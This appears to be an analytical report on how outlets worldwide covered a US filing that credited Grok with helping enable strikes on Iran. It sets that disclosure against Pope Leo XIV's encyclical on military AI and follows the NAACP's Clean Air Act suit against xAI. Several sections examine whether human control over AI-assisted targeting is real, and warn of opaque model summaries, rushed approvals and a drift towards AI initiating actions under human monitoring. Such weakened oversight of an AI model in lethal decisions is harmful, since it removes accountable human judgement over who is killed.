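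Lenta.ru's Russian-language report, *Нейросеть Маска помогла США при ударах по Ирану* ("Musk's neural network helped the US in strikes on Iran", 2026), was much plainer. It credits Der Spiegel, offers no commentary on the war, and closes with Hegseth's remark that removing Anthropic from the Pentagon had been the right decision. The difference in tone may be due to audience, since RT publishes this material in English for foreigners and Lenta.ru writes for Russians, but two articles are too few to establish a pattern.

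Lenta.ru made a serious mistake by reversing the Justice Department's argument. The department had said that the NAACP's lawsuit threatened US security by endangering xAI's power supply. Lenta.ru wrote that the lawsuit alleges the turbines threaten US security and the supply of AI to the army, which makes little sense, since the turbines provide the power. The mistake may have come from Lenta.ru or from the German report. Oneindia's summary had also confused the two sides, which suggests that foreign readers found it hard to follow a case in which the government was trying to end a lawsuit against a private company.

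Iran's state broadcaster chose a milder headline than several Western outlets. Press TV's *US military used Elon Musk’s Grok AI in aerial assaults on Iran* (2026) attributes the claim to the Pentagon and does not say that Grok fired anything. The page's description uses political language only about the war, calling it a "US-Israeli war of aggression", a term for an illegal war. Press TV has a programme called *Still, Minab*, but neither the headline nor the description connects Grok to the school. Press TV had little need to exaggerate Grok's role, because a US official had already said under oath that American software helped to bomb Iran. Like RT, Press TV broadcasts to foreigners, so its wording doesn't show what Iranians read in Persian.

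Iran Herald, a site that reposts other outlets' articles, carried RT's article under its own name. Someone searching for Iranian reactions could easily mistake the site for a Tehran newspaper, but the repost adds no evidence from Iran.

### Pakistan and the Gulf

Pakistan offers the best test of how much the source mattered, because outlets there used different ones. Dawn ran AFP's report, which did not mention civilian deaths. On 19 June, Dunya News ran an almost entirely different account, *Pentagon used Elon Musk's Grok AI to fire missiles at Iran* (2026), which used The Independent's text but credited it only to a "Web Desk".

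Dunya News therefore covered Minab, giving the older figure of at least 175 dead, and reported that analysts thought AI targeting might have contributed. It kept The Independent's exaggerated headline, but also its caution that AI products in Maven "do not explicitly create targets". Dawn described Grok's role more accurately than Dunya News did but reported less about what the bombing did to civilians.

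A third Pakistani headline, Daily Times' *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok linked to US military strikes on Iran* (2026), uses one of the weakest verbs, "linked to". It leaves open how much Grok contributed, which suits the evidence, but also whether Grok contributed at all.

Pakistan borders Iran and had a diplomatic interest in the war's end. Beside the Grok article, Dunya News listed a report that Pakistan's foreign minister had discussed the US-Iran memorandum with his Bahraini counterpart. The Grok article includes none of this, and the only views in it are those of American officials, unnamed analysts and human rights officials.

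The Oman Observer is the only Gulf newspaper represented here. It ran an AFP report that does not mention the Iranian attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the part of the wider story closest to its readers. Newspapers in those two countries had more reason to connect the attacks with the Grok disclosure.

L'Orient Today also left AFP's account of the war unchanged, apart from the error about Maven, even though Lebanon had a stake in the war. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Israeli aircraft struck several areas of southern Lebanon on 17 June despite a peace deal that covered the country.

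### Foreign outlets with other angles

Some coverage in foreign outlets was American in origin. Asia Times, which is based in Hong Kong, ran a text nearly identical to the Common Dreams report, except that it lacks the word "trillionaire". It repeats the error of making Grok the subject of Stanley's sentence about the 2,000 targets. Treating it as an Asian reaction would count the same American article twice.

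In Britain, Sheera, writing for the left-wing site Novara Media, focused on Musk. Under the headline, the site promises to reveal "the trillionaire's role in Operation Epic Fury". Musk's company supplied the model, but the quoted parts of the filing don't describe anything Musk himself did in the campaign. The headline in Middle East Eye, a London-based site, stayed closer to the declaration, keeping Stanley's words "deploy" and "munitions".

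The Next Web, a technology site founded in Amsterdam, commented most openly. Below the headline, Stanciuc wrote of the military claim and the defence of the turbines, "Both claims should alarm us." Stanciuc's alarm about the military claim assumes that Stanley was right. If Grok did little in Iran, the case for protecting its power supply is weaker.

The table sets out the 25 articles. Where the headline does not describe Grok's part, the wording comes from the opening lines.

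| Outlet | Where | Date in June 2026 | Source of the text | Grok's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies of AFP's report | Six countries | Mostly 17 | AFP | "Used in strikes" |
| Haberler | Turkey | 17 | Unclear | "Used" in the attacks |
| Haber7 | Turkey | 17 | The Independent | "Played an active role" |
| SigmaLive | Cyprus | – | AFP, through Le Monde | Tied to strikes |
| Moneycontrol Hindi | India | 17 | Probably AFP | "Wreaked havoc" |
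| Oneindia | India | – | AFP | "Used" in operations |
| Outlook India | India | – | AFP | Helped "execute airstrikes" |
| The Bridge Chronicle | India | – | Unclear | Helped to fire missiles |
| RT | Russia | 16 | Own report | Helped to fire missiles |
| Lenta.ru | Russia | 17 | Der Spiegel | "Helped" in strikes |
| Press TV | Iran | 17 | Unclear | "Used" in aerial assaults |
| Daily Times | Pakistan | 17 | Unclear | "Linked to" strikes |
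| Dunya News | Pakistan | 19 | The Independent | Used to fire missiles |
| VOI | Indonesia | 20 | Anadolu | "Used" in war operations |
| Asia Times | Hong Kong | – | Common Dreams | Helped to carry out attacks |
| Middle East Eye | Britain | 17 | Own report | Used to deploy munitions |
| Sheera | Britain | 18 | Own report | Used to fire missiles |
| Stanciuc | Netherlands | 17 | Own commentary | "Helped strike" targets |

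Four of the headlines, from Russia, India, Pakistan and Britain, connect Grok with firing missiles. These countries had very different relations with Washington and Tehran. The Pakistani headline ran with The Independent's text, and the others may also have drawn on the British paper, although RT's may have appeared first.

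## Pope Leo's warnings set against the disclosure

Pope Leo XIV had warned about AI in the Iran war a month before the Justice Department's lawyers credited Grok with 2,000 strikes. He spoke about it at a Rome university on 14 May, and on 25 May he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (one of the highest forms of Catholic teaching). Only one known article from June or July set his warnings against the disclosure, and it did so in a single sentence. The Pentagon's use of Grok seemed to be an example of what Leo feared, but it may not break the conditions he laid down.

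### The speech at La Sapienza

Leo told students and academics at La Sapienza that events in Ukraine, Gaza and the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran showed "the inhuman evolution of the relationship between war and new technologies". He called it a "spiral of annihilation", according to Rome Reports' *At the largest university in Europe, Leo XIV raises his voice*. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war, tells students they are not algorithm* (2026) also quotes him calling for vigilance over AI systems, "so that they do not remove responsibility from human choices".

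Much of his criticism was about money. Winfield and Santalucia (2026) reported in *Pope Leo condemns use of AI warfare and the 'spiral of annihilation'* that he denounced investment in AI and high-tech weapons. He told his audience not to call rearmament "defense" when it increases tension and takes funds from schools and health care. Exaudi's *We are a desire, not an algorithm!* (2026) records that he also asked what use it was to train a professional "who does not cultivate their conscience".

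Leo mentioned Iran but did not name any AI model. In mid-May, officials had not yet publicly connected Grok with the bombing, and news reports had instead linked it to Claude.

### War in *Magnifica Humanitas*

The encyclical is 42,300 words long, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, and covers work, education, family life and the environment as well as war. At its launch on 25 May, Leo said AI must be "disarmed", a word he had chosen deliberately and meant to apply to more than weapons. *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (Love, 2026) quotes a passage in which he describes the "armed" mentality as a race "for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. Leo adds that disarming technology doesn't mean rejecting it.

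In paragraph 197 Leo writes that the use of AI in war must be subject to "the most rigorous ethical constraints", which seems to allow some use. In the next paragraph he warns that AI will make war faster and more impersonal, lower the threshold for violence and reduce victims to data. He rules out entrusting lethal or irreversible decisions to artificial systems and writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable".

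Paragraph 200 contains three conditions:

1. A human being must be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility. Nobody may let blame be "collapsed into 'the machine'".
2. Nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". It must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
3. Countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

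The exact wording of Leo's second condition matters for Grok. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes it in full, but the US bishops' conference (USCCB) left out "opaque" and "effective" in its summary. The military could come close to meeting the bishops' shorter version by having a person approve every strike, but it could still fail Leo's version if that person could not understand how the software chose the target or had no real chance to refuse it.

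Little of this was new for the Vatican. In 2024, Pope Francis spoke about autonomous weapons and the Holy See called for a permanent ban on them. The conditions also do not depend on Catholic belief. David Scheffer, the first US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the encyclical closely echoes established principles of international law.

### Whether a war can still be just

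Leo's remarks on war had already drawn him into a public quarrel with the Trump administration. In April he posted that no follower of Christ can side with people who "today drop bombs", according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo begins to update just war theory* (2026). Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, responded on 14 April at a Turning Point USA event in Georgia. He said the Pope should "be careful" when talking about theology, and cited a more than 1,000-year-old tradition of just war theory.

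Under that doctrine, a war is always tragic but can be a legitimate defence against grave and certain aggression. A proper authority must wage it, after peaceful alternatives have failed and with a serious prospect of success, and it must not cause greater evils than it prevents. According to *Catholic Just War Theory* (Ham, 2026), Vance recalled American soldiers liberating France and the Holocaust camps, and argued that the war on Iran belonged to the same tradition. Vance's examples are a good reply to the claim that God can never favour an army, but they don't show that the attack on Iran met the doctrine's tests.

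Leo wrote in paragraph 192 of the encyclical that just war theory "has all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and is "now outdated". He still allowed for a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". ARY News' *Pope calls idea of 'just war' put forward by US 'outdated'* presented this as a reply to Washington. It may have been one, but Love points out that Leo never mentions the US-Israeli war on Iran in the encyclical.

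He did so on 6 June, when a journalist on his flight to Spain asked about Vance's argument. "There is no just war there," Leo said, as quoted in OPB's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026). A Religion News Service reporter on the plane translated the same answer as "the notion of a just war no longer applies", according to Letters from Leo's *“No Just War” in Iran*. The Vatican's official English text limits the remark to Iran. In that version, Leo was using just war doctrine as intended, to judge a particular war, whereas in the reporter's translation he was abandoning the doctrine.

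Catholic writers disagreed about how far he had gone. Two days after the flight, the Jesuit magazine America published Winright's (2026) *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* The notes to a podcast by Albert and Wiley (2026), *Balancing Morality and Lethality in Military AI*, say that he "denounced centuries of Church doctrine". Love answers such claims with "Not exactly". She says popes have for decades put more weight on preventing and ending wars than on justifying them, and that Leo still accepts a case such as Ukraine's defence against Russia. Love advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, so she has reason to stress continuity, but the exception for self-defence is in the text.

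Critics had two main objections. The Patriot Post (2026), a conservative American site, argued that Christians had been using just war criteria to challenge the Iran strikes, asking whether diplomacy was exhausted while Omani mediators still saw a deal within reach, whether the president needed new authority from Congress, and whether the civilian deaths were proportionate. Without the criteria, it argued, people would have "no vocabulary left" for holding a government to account. This is a strong point, and accepting it doesn't require supporting the war.

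Craig Albert, a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, raised the second objection. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) accepts that better tools for diplomacy exist, but replies that aggressors also exist and that technology that helps keep peace can also help them attack. He thinks fighting sometimes prevents more harm than pacifism would.

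In PBS News' *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, Christopher Hale explained Leo's reasoning differently, saying the doctrine had never accounted for a world in which humans were not making the decisions. Leo himself, on the plane and in paragraph 192, cited the destructive power of modern weapons and the availability of dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, though Hale's point may also be part of his thinking.

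The distinction matters because Grok has almost no bearing on whether the United States should have gone to war. Careful human review of all 13,000 targets would not have made an unjust war just. Even if Vance was right about the war, the military could still have broken the three conditions in paragraph 200, which concern how people use force once a war has begun.

### The one article that made the connection

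Murray Hunter's *Grok AI and the new era of AI-enabled warfare* (2026) is the only known article that names both Leo and the disclosure. It appeared on 23 June in On Line Opinion, an Australian e-journal. The article's summary says that while Leo "frets" about AI targeting military personnel autonomously, "reality has leapfrogged him".

Hunter's account of Grok and Iran doesn't support that sentence. He writes that AI systems including Grok and Claude helped identify and rank targets faster, and that Grok and similar models help to combine intelligence, answer questions about data and automate workflows. These are all forms of decision support. He also cites Amodei's statement that a human made the final decision at Minab. He comes closest to describing autonomy when he discusses attack drones that can navigate through jamming and coordinate in swarms, but he describes no strike in Iran in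 which a machine chose the target by itself.

The summary also misstates Leo's concern. At La Sapienza he warned about people losing responsibility for their own choices, which can happen even when a person still fires the weapon. His concern extended beyond soldiers and autonomous weapons.

Hunter seems to have relied heavily on RT. In his opening he describes the data centres as "battlefield infrastructure" and compares them with munitions plants, as RT did, and he uses the same Palantir slogan and quotation from the company's chief executive. Like RT, he quotes Stanley's main clause correctly, with Maven's workflows as the subject.

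Other writers had connected Leo, Maven and Grok before the filing, but only two at a time. A contributor to the blog Catholic Moral Theology objected to Hegseth's plan to integrate Grok, saying it ignored the model's known flaws and the just war tradition. The writer asked whether Catholics could "licitly participate" in the US military-industrial complex at all. In May, The Mary Sue's *Pope Leo just called out the real villains behind AI warfare* (2026) connected the La Sapienza speech to Maven. CBS News connected the encyclical to Maven, drawing on its own visit to US exercises in Morocco where troops used systems linked to Maven.

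Most Catholic writers on military AI did not take up the news of 15 June, though it gave them a much better example than they had before. Albert's article came out three weeks after the filing and doesn't mention Grok. Love's, in the July/August issue of Arms Control Today, names Musk, but only to criticise his remark that humanity may be a "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Religion News Service's *Magnifica Humanitas* page lists a column headed "AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns", illustrated with a 26 June photograph of a Ukrainian drone crew. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026), an August post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, applies Leo's call to "disarm" AI literally to autonomous weapons. Owuamanam, who is training as a Jesuit, wants a treaty to prohibit the ones designed to target people. He warns that automated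 force will do the most harm to those least able to build or resist it.

Subscriber newsletters and the Catholic press in other languages may contain more examples. Few are known, plausibly because the Church had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons and, on the available evidence, Grok is not one. The US bishops also used autonomous weapons as their example when they explained paragraph 200.

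Leo's warnings contrasted more sharply with the use of Claude than with the use of Grok, because Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part in the Vatican launch of the encyclical, and his company's model was probably the main language model in Maven during the first four days of bombing. Anthropic could reply that it had lost its Pentagon business partly by refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons, a limit close to Leo's second condition, whereas xAI had accepted "all lawful use".

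### Does human approval satisfy the second condition?

The Australian Army Research Centre distinguishes decision support and autonomy from decision delegation, in which a system carries out actions after someone authorises them. Every use of Grok that Stanley is known to have described, from planning to medical supply, fits decision support.

This gives the Pentagon a good defence. Leo forbids people to delegate lethal decisions, and summarising a report or ranking a list is not a decision to kill. Admiral Cooper had said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, and according to public accounts of Maven, a person gives the order. Albert, who shares Leo's opposition to fully autonomous weapons, points out that not all military AI is an autonomous weapon. He also reads paragraph 197 as leaving "a narrow door open" for AI under strict limits, since it would make little sense to regulate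 something Leo had banned outright.

There is also a moral argument for using such software. Albert says AI could help to identify targets correctly, notice when civilians gather around one, and allow smaller strikes. If so, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths. But he admits there is not enough evidence that military AI reduces harm in practice, and that the wars in Iran and Gaza support Leo's warning.

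A person can keep the final decision and still lose control of much that leads up to it. Annett and Giordano write that AI systems across the department's networks increasingly determine which data count as valuable, which patterns get priority and how options appear to commanders. An officer who chooses freely from a list may never learn what the software left off it. According to Albert, the person approving the strike would find an error introduced early in the process "exceedingly difficult" to identify.

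A language model makes this problem worse than older software does. An analyst can compare a yellow box on a screen with the vehicle inside it, but the only sure way to check a summary of a thousand pages is to read them all, and the military uses the model because nobody has time to do that. Commanders have long relied on summaries by staff officers, who may also leave out something important when tired, but a commander can question an officer, who can explain the choice and take the blame for it. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may not match how the model reached its answer. This is the strongest reason to think that Grok, if staff used it to choose targets, could make the process "opaque" in Leo's sense.

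Haste could make human control ineffective even where the software is clear. RUSI says the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a goal for Maven of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 soldiers, as in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, shared that work, each soldier would have 72 seconds per decision, which is enough time to confirm a label on an image but not to investigate a building.

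However, the same article wrongly suggests that Cooper confirmed the military had reached the goal in Iran. He said that processes that once took hours or days now took seconds, but he gave no number of decisions per hour. US forces hit about 42 targets an hour on the first day. That figure doesn't disprove the claim, because one strike may involve many small decisions. Still, the 3.6 seconds should not be quoted as the time anyone had to approve an Iranian target.

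Leo presumably uses "self-aware" to mean that the person in control must understand the decision and feel how serious it is. Schwartz's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites a warning from David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London about "cognitive off-loading", in which the overseer feels "detached" from the consequences because a computer has done the thinking. An officer in that state would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each strike, but would not meet Leo's standard of self-aware control.

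The disclosure doesn't show whether the second condition was met, because Stanley is not known to have said how anyone reviewed Grok's output. The Minab strike is better evidence that human control failed, but the model used there was probably Claude, and old data and bypassed warnings explain much of what went wrong.

The distinction between AI support and delegation to AI, which protects the Pentagon, may also weaken. Albert cites reporting on a revision of US targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Until now a human has initiated the action. If people only watch and can intervene, the military will have moved from support towards delegation, and its claim that people make the decisions will be much harder to defend against Leo's text.

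### Responsibility and the arms race

The first condition is easier to meet in theory. Somebody in the US chain of command ordered each of the 2,000 strikes, and Maven's records may show who. In the known wording, Leo doesn't specify whether the public must be able to trace responsibility or whether it is enough that the authorities can. The military may already comply if only the authorities need to trace it, but it plainly does not if the public must be able to, since nobody outside the government knows who approved the strike on Minab.

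Leo warned against shifting blame onto the machine, and the Justice Department's lawyers did the same with credit when they wrote that Grok "enabled" 2,000 strikes. They were describing a success and had no need to hide who was responsible. But an official who credits software this way will find it awkward to insist, after a mistake, that the software was only a tool.

The third condition applies to governments, so no single use of Grok could meet or violate it. The United States has done little to advance it. In November 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Catholic Moral Theology. The main international initiatives on military AI are voluntary, and Albert considers them inadequate. He wants binding law, and proposes that the United States make responsible AI standards a condition of joint operations, intelligence sharing and defence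 purchasing with its partners. He still opposes a pause, because he thinks democracies that held back would leave vulnerable people exposed to enemies who did not.

Whatever Grok did in Iran, the filing conflicts most clearly with the encyclical over computing power. Stanley told the court that xAI's ability to run data centres on a massive scale was "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production". Three weeks earlier, Leo had asked governments to stop treating algorithms and data as armaments in a contest for dominance. The two men agree that computing power has become a kind of weapon, but Leo concluded that governments must disarm, while Stanley concluded that the government must protect the supply, even against neighbours suing over air pollution.

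## What campaigners, lawmakers and the public did next, June to December 2026

The neighbours' lawyers responded within a day. On 16 June the NAACP, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center accused the Trump administration of a "power grab" at the expense of local communities, the courts and Congress. Their joint statement, *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (NAACP, 2026), does not mention Iran or Grok and refers only to "vague national security concerns".

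The campaigners had good reason to ignore the 2,000 targets. The government had argued that the court could not review its reasons for ending the suit, so disproving Stanley's claim about Iran would not have saved the case. The two sides then argued over who may enforce the Clean Air Act, and the campaigners won twice in October.

### Whether the security argument was a pretext

In the three groups' June statement, Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's director of enforcement, said, "This isn't about national security." In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*, she added that the government was turning communities into "sacrifice zones" so that companies could build data centres faster. Justin Pearson, a Democratic state representative from Memphis, told the Memphis Flyer that the security claim was a "fear-mongering cop-out" and that xAI's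 pollution was the real threat to national security.

In *Trump's DOJ Attempts to Erode Another Pillar of Citizens' Involvement*, Public Citizen's Reinoehl wrote that Musk had spent $250 million to help Trump win the 2024 election and that the administration was now shielding a donor's company. The donation is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove why the Justice Department acted. The Pentagon had just lost Claude, so it also had its own interest in keeping a supplier running.

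The scope of the government's request is better evidence for the charge. If the military feared losing computing power, it had grounds to oppose an injunction that would stop the turbines. But the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the whole suit "with prejudice", which would also have ended the claim for fines over past pollution and prevented the NAACP from bringing the suit again.

The fines the NAACP sought were too small to force xAI to shut down a data centre. They were up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reported that Governor Reeves, in his letter to the court, put xAI's investment in Mississippi at about $20 billion. Ten year-long violations fined at the maximum rate would cost less than 3 percent of that.

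The NAACP had also proposed a less drastic way for the government to take part, as a defendant alongside xAI or as an outside adviser to the court. The government could then have made its security case against the injunction while leaving the decision to the judge. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI argued that the Act did not allow the government to take part in this way.

The security concern may have been sincere, but it justified only part of what the government wanted. For the rest, its lawyers relied on a theory of presidential power that would apply equally to a polluter with no military customers.

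The campaigners also exaggerated when they said the government wanted xAI to be allowed to break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". The government's lawyers never conceded that xAI had broken the law, and pointed out that Mississippi's regulator had decided the turbines needed no permits. But the campaigners were right that, under the government's theory, a judge would have to dismiss the case even if the violation were obvious.

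### The government's case for a veto

The Clean Air Act already lets the government block a citizen suit by suing the polluter itself and pursuing that case diligently. Plaintiffs must give 60 days' notice for most such claims, which gives the government time to sue first. The government did not sue xAI, and instead argued that its right to join a citizen suit included the right to end it.

Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* describes this argument as novel. The law firm defends companies against citizen suits, so it had no obvious reason to play down the government's chances. It noted that the same logic could apply to the laws on clean water, hazardous waste and endangered species, under which private groups have brought thousands of cases.

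The government's lawyers relied heavily on *Gwaltney*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision that said citizen suits are meant to "supplement rather than to supplant" official enforcement. The court imagined a regulator that orders a polluter to comply and agrees not to seek penalties. If private groups could then sue for those penalties, the regulator would lose control over how to enforce the law. The government's lawyers said the NAACP's suit was a greater intrusion because the government wanted no penalty or order against xAI.

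That difference can also be used against the lawyers. In the *Gwaltney* example, and in the lower-court rulings the lawyers cited with it, officials had acted against the pollution by ordering the polluter to comply, reaching a settlement or going to court. No federal or state agency had acted against xAI. The lawyers replied that the government had not failed to enforce the law, because it had considered the case and decided that enforcement would be against the public interest. On that reading, officials could defeat any citizen suit by saying they had considered the case.

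Two other authorities cited in the memorandum fit the government's theory poorly, because both leave the decision to a judge and the government said the judge had no decision to make. According to a footnote in *Laidlaw*, a 2000 Supreme Court decision, a government that opposes a citizen suit may join it to bring its views "to the attention of the court". The expectation in a 1970 Senate report was that courts would weigh such suits against what the agency had done and dismiss some of them.

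The constitutional argument was stronger. The president's power under Article II to carry out federal law includes deciding when not to prosecute. When the government objects, a group pursuing penalties owed to the Treasury therefore looks rather like an unappointed public prosecutor, or what Justice Antonin Scalia called "a self-appointed mini-EPA" in his *Laidlaw* dissent. The government accepted that people may sue under civil rights and competition laws, because those plaintiffs can win something for themselves, such as a job or damages.

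The majority in *Laidlaw* had rejected part of this reasoning, holding that a fine paid to the Treasury can still help a plaintiff by deterring the polluter from doing the same thing again. The government's lawyers admitted that this holding bound the Mississippi court but reserved the right to challenge it on appeal.

They had some reason for hope in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, Texas and Louisiana. In a 2024 pollution case against ExxonMobil, eight of its judges warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, but one of their three reasons was that the government supported that suit, whereas it opposed the one against xAI.

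### The campaigners' answer

The NAACP began by questioning who had the right to join the case. In their memorandum, the government's lawyers quote the Clean Air Act as providing that, "if not a party", the United States "may intervene as a matter of right at any time". The lawyers supplied the words "the United States", which are outside the quotation marks. The Act gives this right to the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the NAACP pointed out (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA Joins DOJ's Legal Defense of Musk's xAI*). The lawyers had changed the subject of Stanley's sentence about Iran in the same way.

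The substitution was less misleading here, since the Justice Department normally represents the EPA in court. But it made a power that Congress had given to one official look like a general right of the executive branch. The NAACP asked the judge to strike the government's request. On 7 July the government replied that the NAACP's challenge "falls woefully short of the high bar for striking filings", according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026). By the next day the EPA itself had joined the effort, which largely removed the objection.

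In its main brief, filed around 10 July, the NAACP opposed xAI's own request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that the turbines were "mobile" and so needed no permits, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits were unconstitutional. According to MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026), the NAACP replied that Congress had authorised private enforcement, that common law had precedents for it, and that no court had ever ruled otherwise. The NAACP also accused xAI of trying to write its own rules.

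The government also cited *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, against the campaigners, arguing that a judge has no say once the rules entitle the government to a dismissal. *Polansky* concerned the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep a share of the money. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the plaintiffs answered that the wording of that law differs materially from that of the Clean Air Act.

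This was probably their best point. Congress expressly gave the government the power to dismiss private suits under the False Claims Act. It included no similar power in the Clean Air Act's section on citizen suits, although it did specify there how the government could pre-empt one. Public Citizen's version of the argument was weaker. Reinoehl wrote that the government was misusing the diligent prosecution rule to block the case, but its lawyers had cited that rule only as further evidence that the government has priority over private groups.

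### The August hearing and the October rulings

Judge Debra Brown had scheduled a hearing for 24 August on whether to stop the turbines while the case continued. In a mid-July brief, the NAACP argued that xAI had not seriously disputed how much the plant polluted or that it had no permit, according to MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The hearing was evidently delayed, because on 12 October xAI described it as still "looming".

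Brown had not ruled on the government's request by mid-September, so on 18 September the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, arguing that her delay amounted to a "constructive denial". xAI supported the appeal and told the court that Brown had already said she intended to keep the government out. Because Brown had not yet ruled, the Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental and climate justice, said the appeals court had recognised "the importance of following Civil Procedure 101", according to Earthjustice.

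On 19 October, Brown let the government join the suit after all, holding that the EPA administrator had a right to do so. She called the appeal premature and rejected the government's claim that it could end the case. She wrote that there was "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that gave it this power, and she did not share its constitutional doubts. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, quotes her view that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the law.

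Brown had given the government until 23 October to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part, according to The Dispute Index. The government met the deadline with a complaint against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection. She had rejected that argument four days earlier, so the government's lawyers may mainly have wanted to preserve the issue for an appeal. In a footnote reported by Bot Mutiny, they explained that the government had not joined as a defendant and so did not need to answer the pollution claims.

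On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Mississippi's regulator had told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of this view but held that this view did not bind the court, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She wrote that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted.

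She also answered the Article II argument. People who bring citizen suits act "on their own behalf, in their own name", she wrote, and seek penalties that remedy harm to themselves, so they are not using the president's power. Her reasoning follows the majority in *Laidlaw* and distinguishes citizen suits from False Claims Act suits, which private people bring in the government's name.

Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. But unless an appeals court overrules her, xAI has lost its main explanation for running the turbines without permits. The regulator's letter may still help the company if the court sets a fine, because it supports xAI's claim that it acted in good faith.

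The passages that the press and the plaintiffs have quoted from the two rulings do not deal with what Grok did in Iran. News reports continued to link Grok to the strikes. In June, Mississippi Today had written cautiously that the military used Grok in "recent attacks". By 21 October, Lin was reporting for the same outlet that the chatbot had "helped launch missiles".

### What an injunction would switch off

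The security argument could still matter when Brown considers the injunction, because she must weigh the public interest. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that cutting the power would affect "hundreds of millions of customers and users" and cost the company billions of dollars. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI also said the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

Either side can use that last detail. It means a shutdown would affect much more than Grok and so do more harm, but it also suggests that the site has commercial capacity xAI might be able to divert to the military.

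The NAACP's complaint in April covered 27 turbines that could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By 16 June the campaigners had counted 59 turbines and put the possible total at more than 5,300 tons of nitrogen oxides, along with 433 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde. These are estimates of what the plant could emit, and its actual emissions may be lower. In October Lin put the number of turbines at 69, though xAI told the appeals court that it had already removed nearly a dozen.

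xAI denies that the turbines harm air quality. It cites monitoring data, its own experts' modelling, and the area's official status as meeting federal limits for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP had said in April that the region already failed national smog standards. Both may be right, since an area can keep its official status for some time after its readings get worse.

Delaying the hearing helps xAI. In March, Mississippi approved permits for permanent turbines at the site, and a state order sets a date for retiring each temporary one. If the hearing keeps being postponed, the temporary turbines could be gone before Brown rules, leaving only fines to decide.

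State regulators recently let xAI run some of the temporary turbines for another five months because their permanent replacements were late. A turbine installed in August 2025 could therefore stay for 17 months, until about January 2027, although regulators had exempted it from needing a permit partly because it would be there for less than 12 months.

### Congress and the Pentagon

Members of Congress had started asking about AI targeting well before the filing. More than 120 House Democrats asked about the Minab school on 12 March, and Senator Warren asked about Grok's access to classified systems three days later. The Pentagon praised Grok and xAI in its reply to Warren but did not say what it was using the model for.

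Stanley partly answered the question three months later, in a declaration to a court that had not asked it. In her letter of 6 July, three weeks after the filing, Warren asked about something Stanley had left out: how the department decides what level of human judgement is appropriate. Her question is more useful than asking whether a human approves each strike, because officials had already said that one does. An answer would have to cover how long reviewers spend on a target and what they can see of the software's reasoning.

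The House Democrats' question about Minab was also still open in late November, when the Pentagon had yet to publish its findings.

Meanwhile the Pentagon gave more of its staff access to Grok through a release on GenAI.mil, which Fortune reported on 1 September. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so the release does not show whether Grok's part in choosing targets has grown. On 12 October xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the department "deploys Grok for active military operations", and on 23 October the government repeated the claim about the 2,000 targets in its complaint against the NAACP. Both xAI and the government were trying to protect xAI's power supply, which gave them a strong reason to present the military as heavily dependent on Grok.
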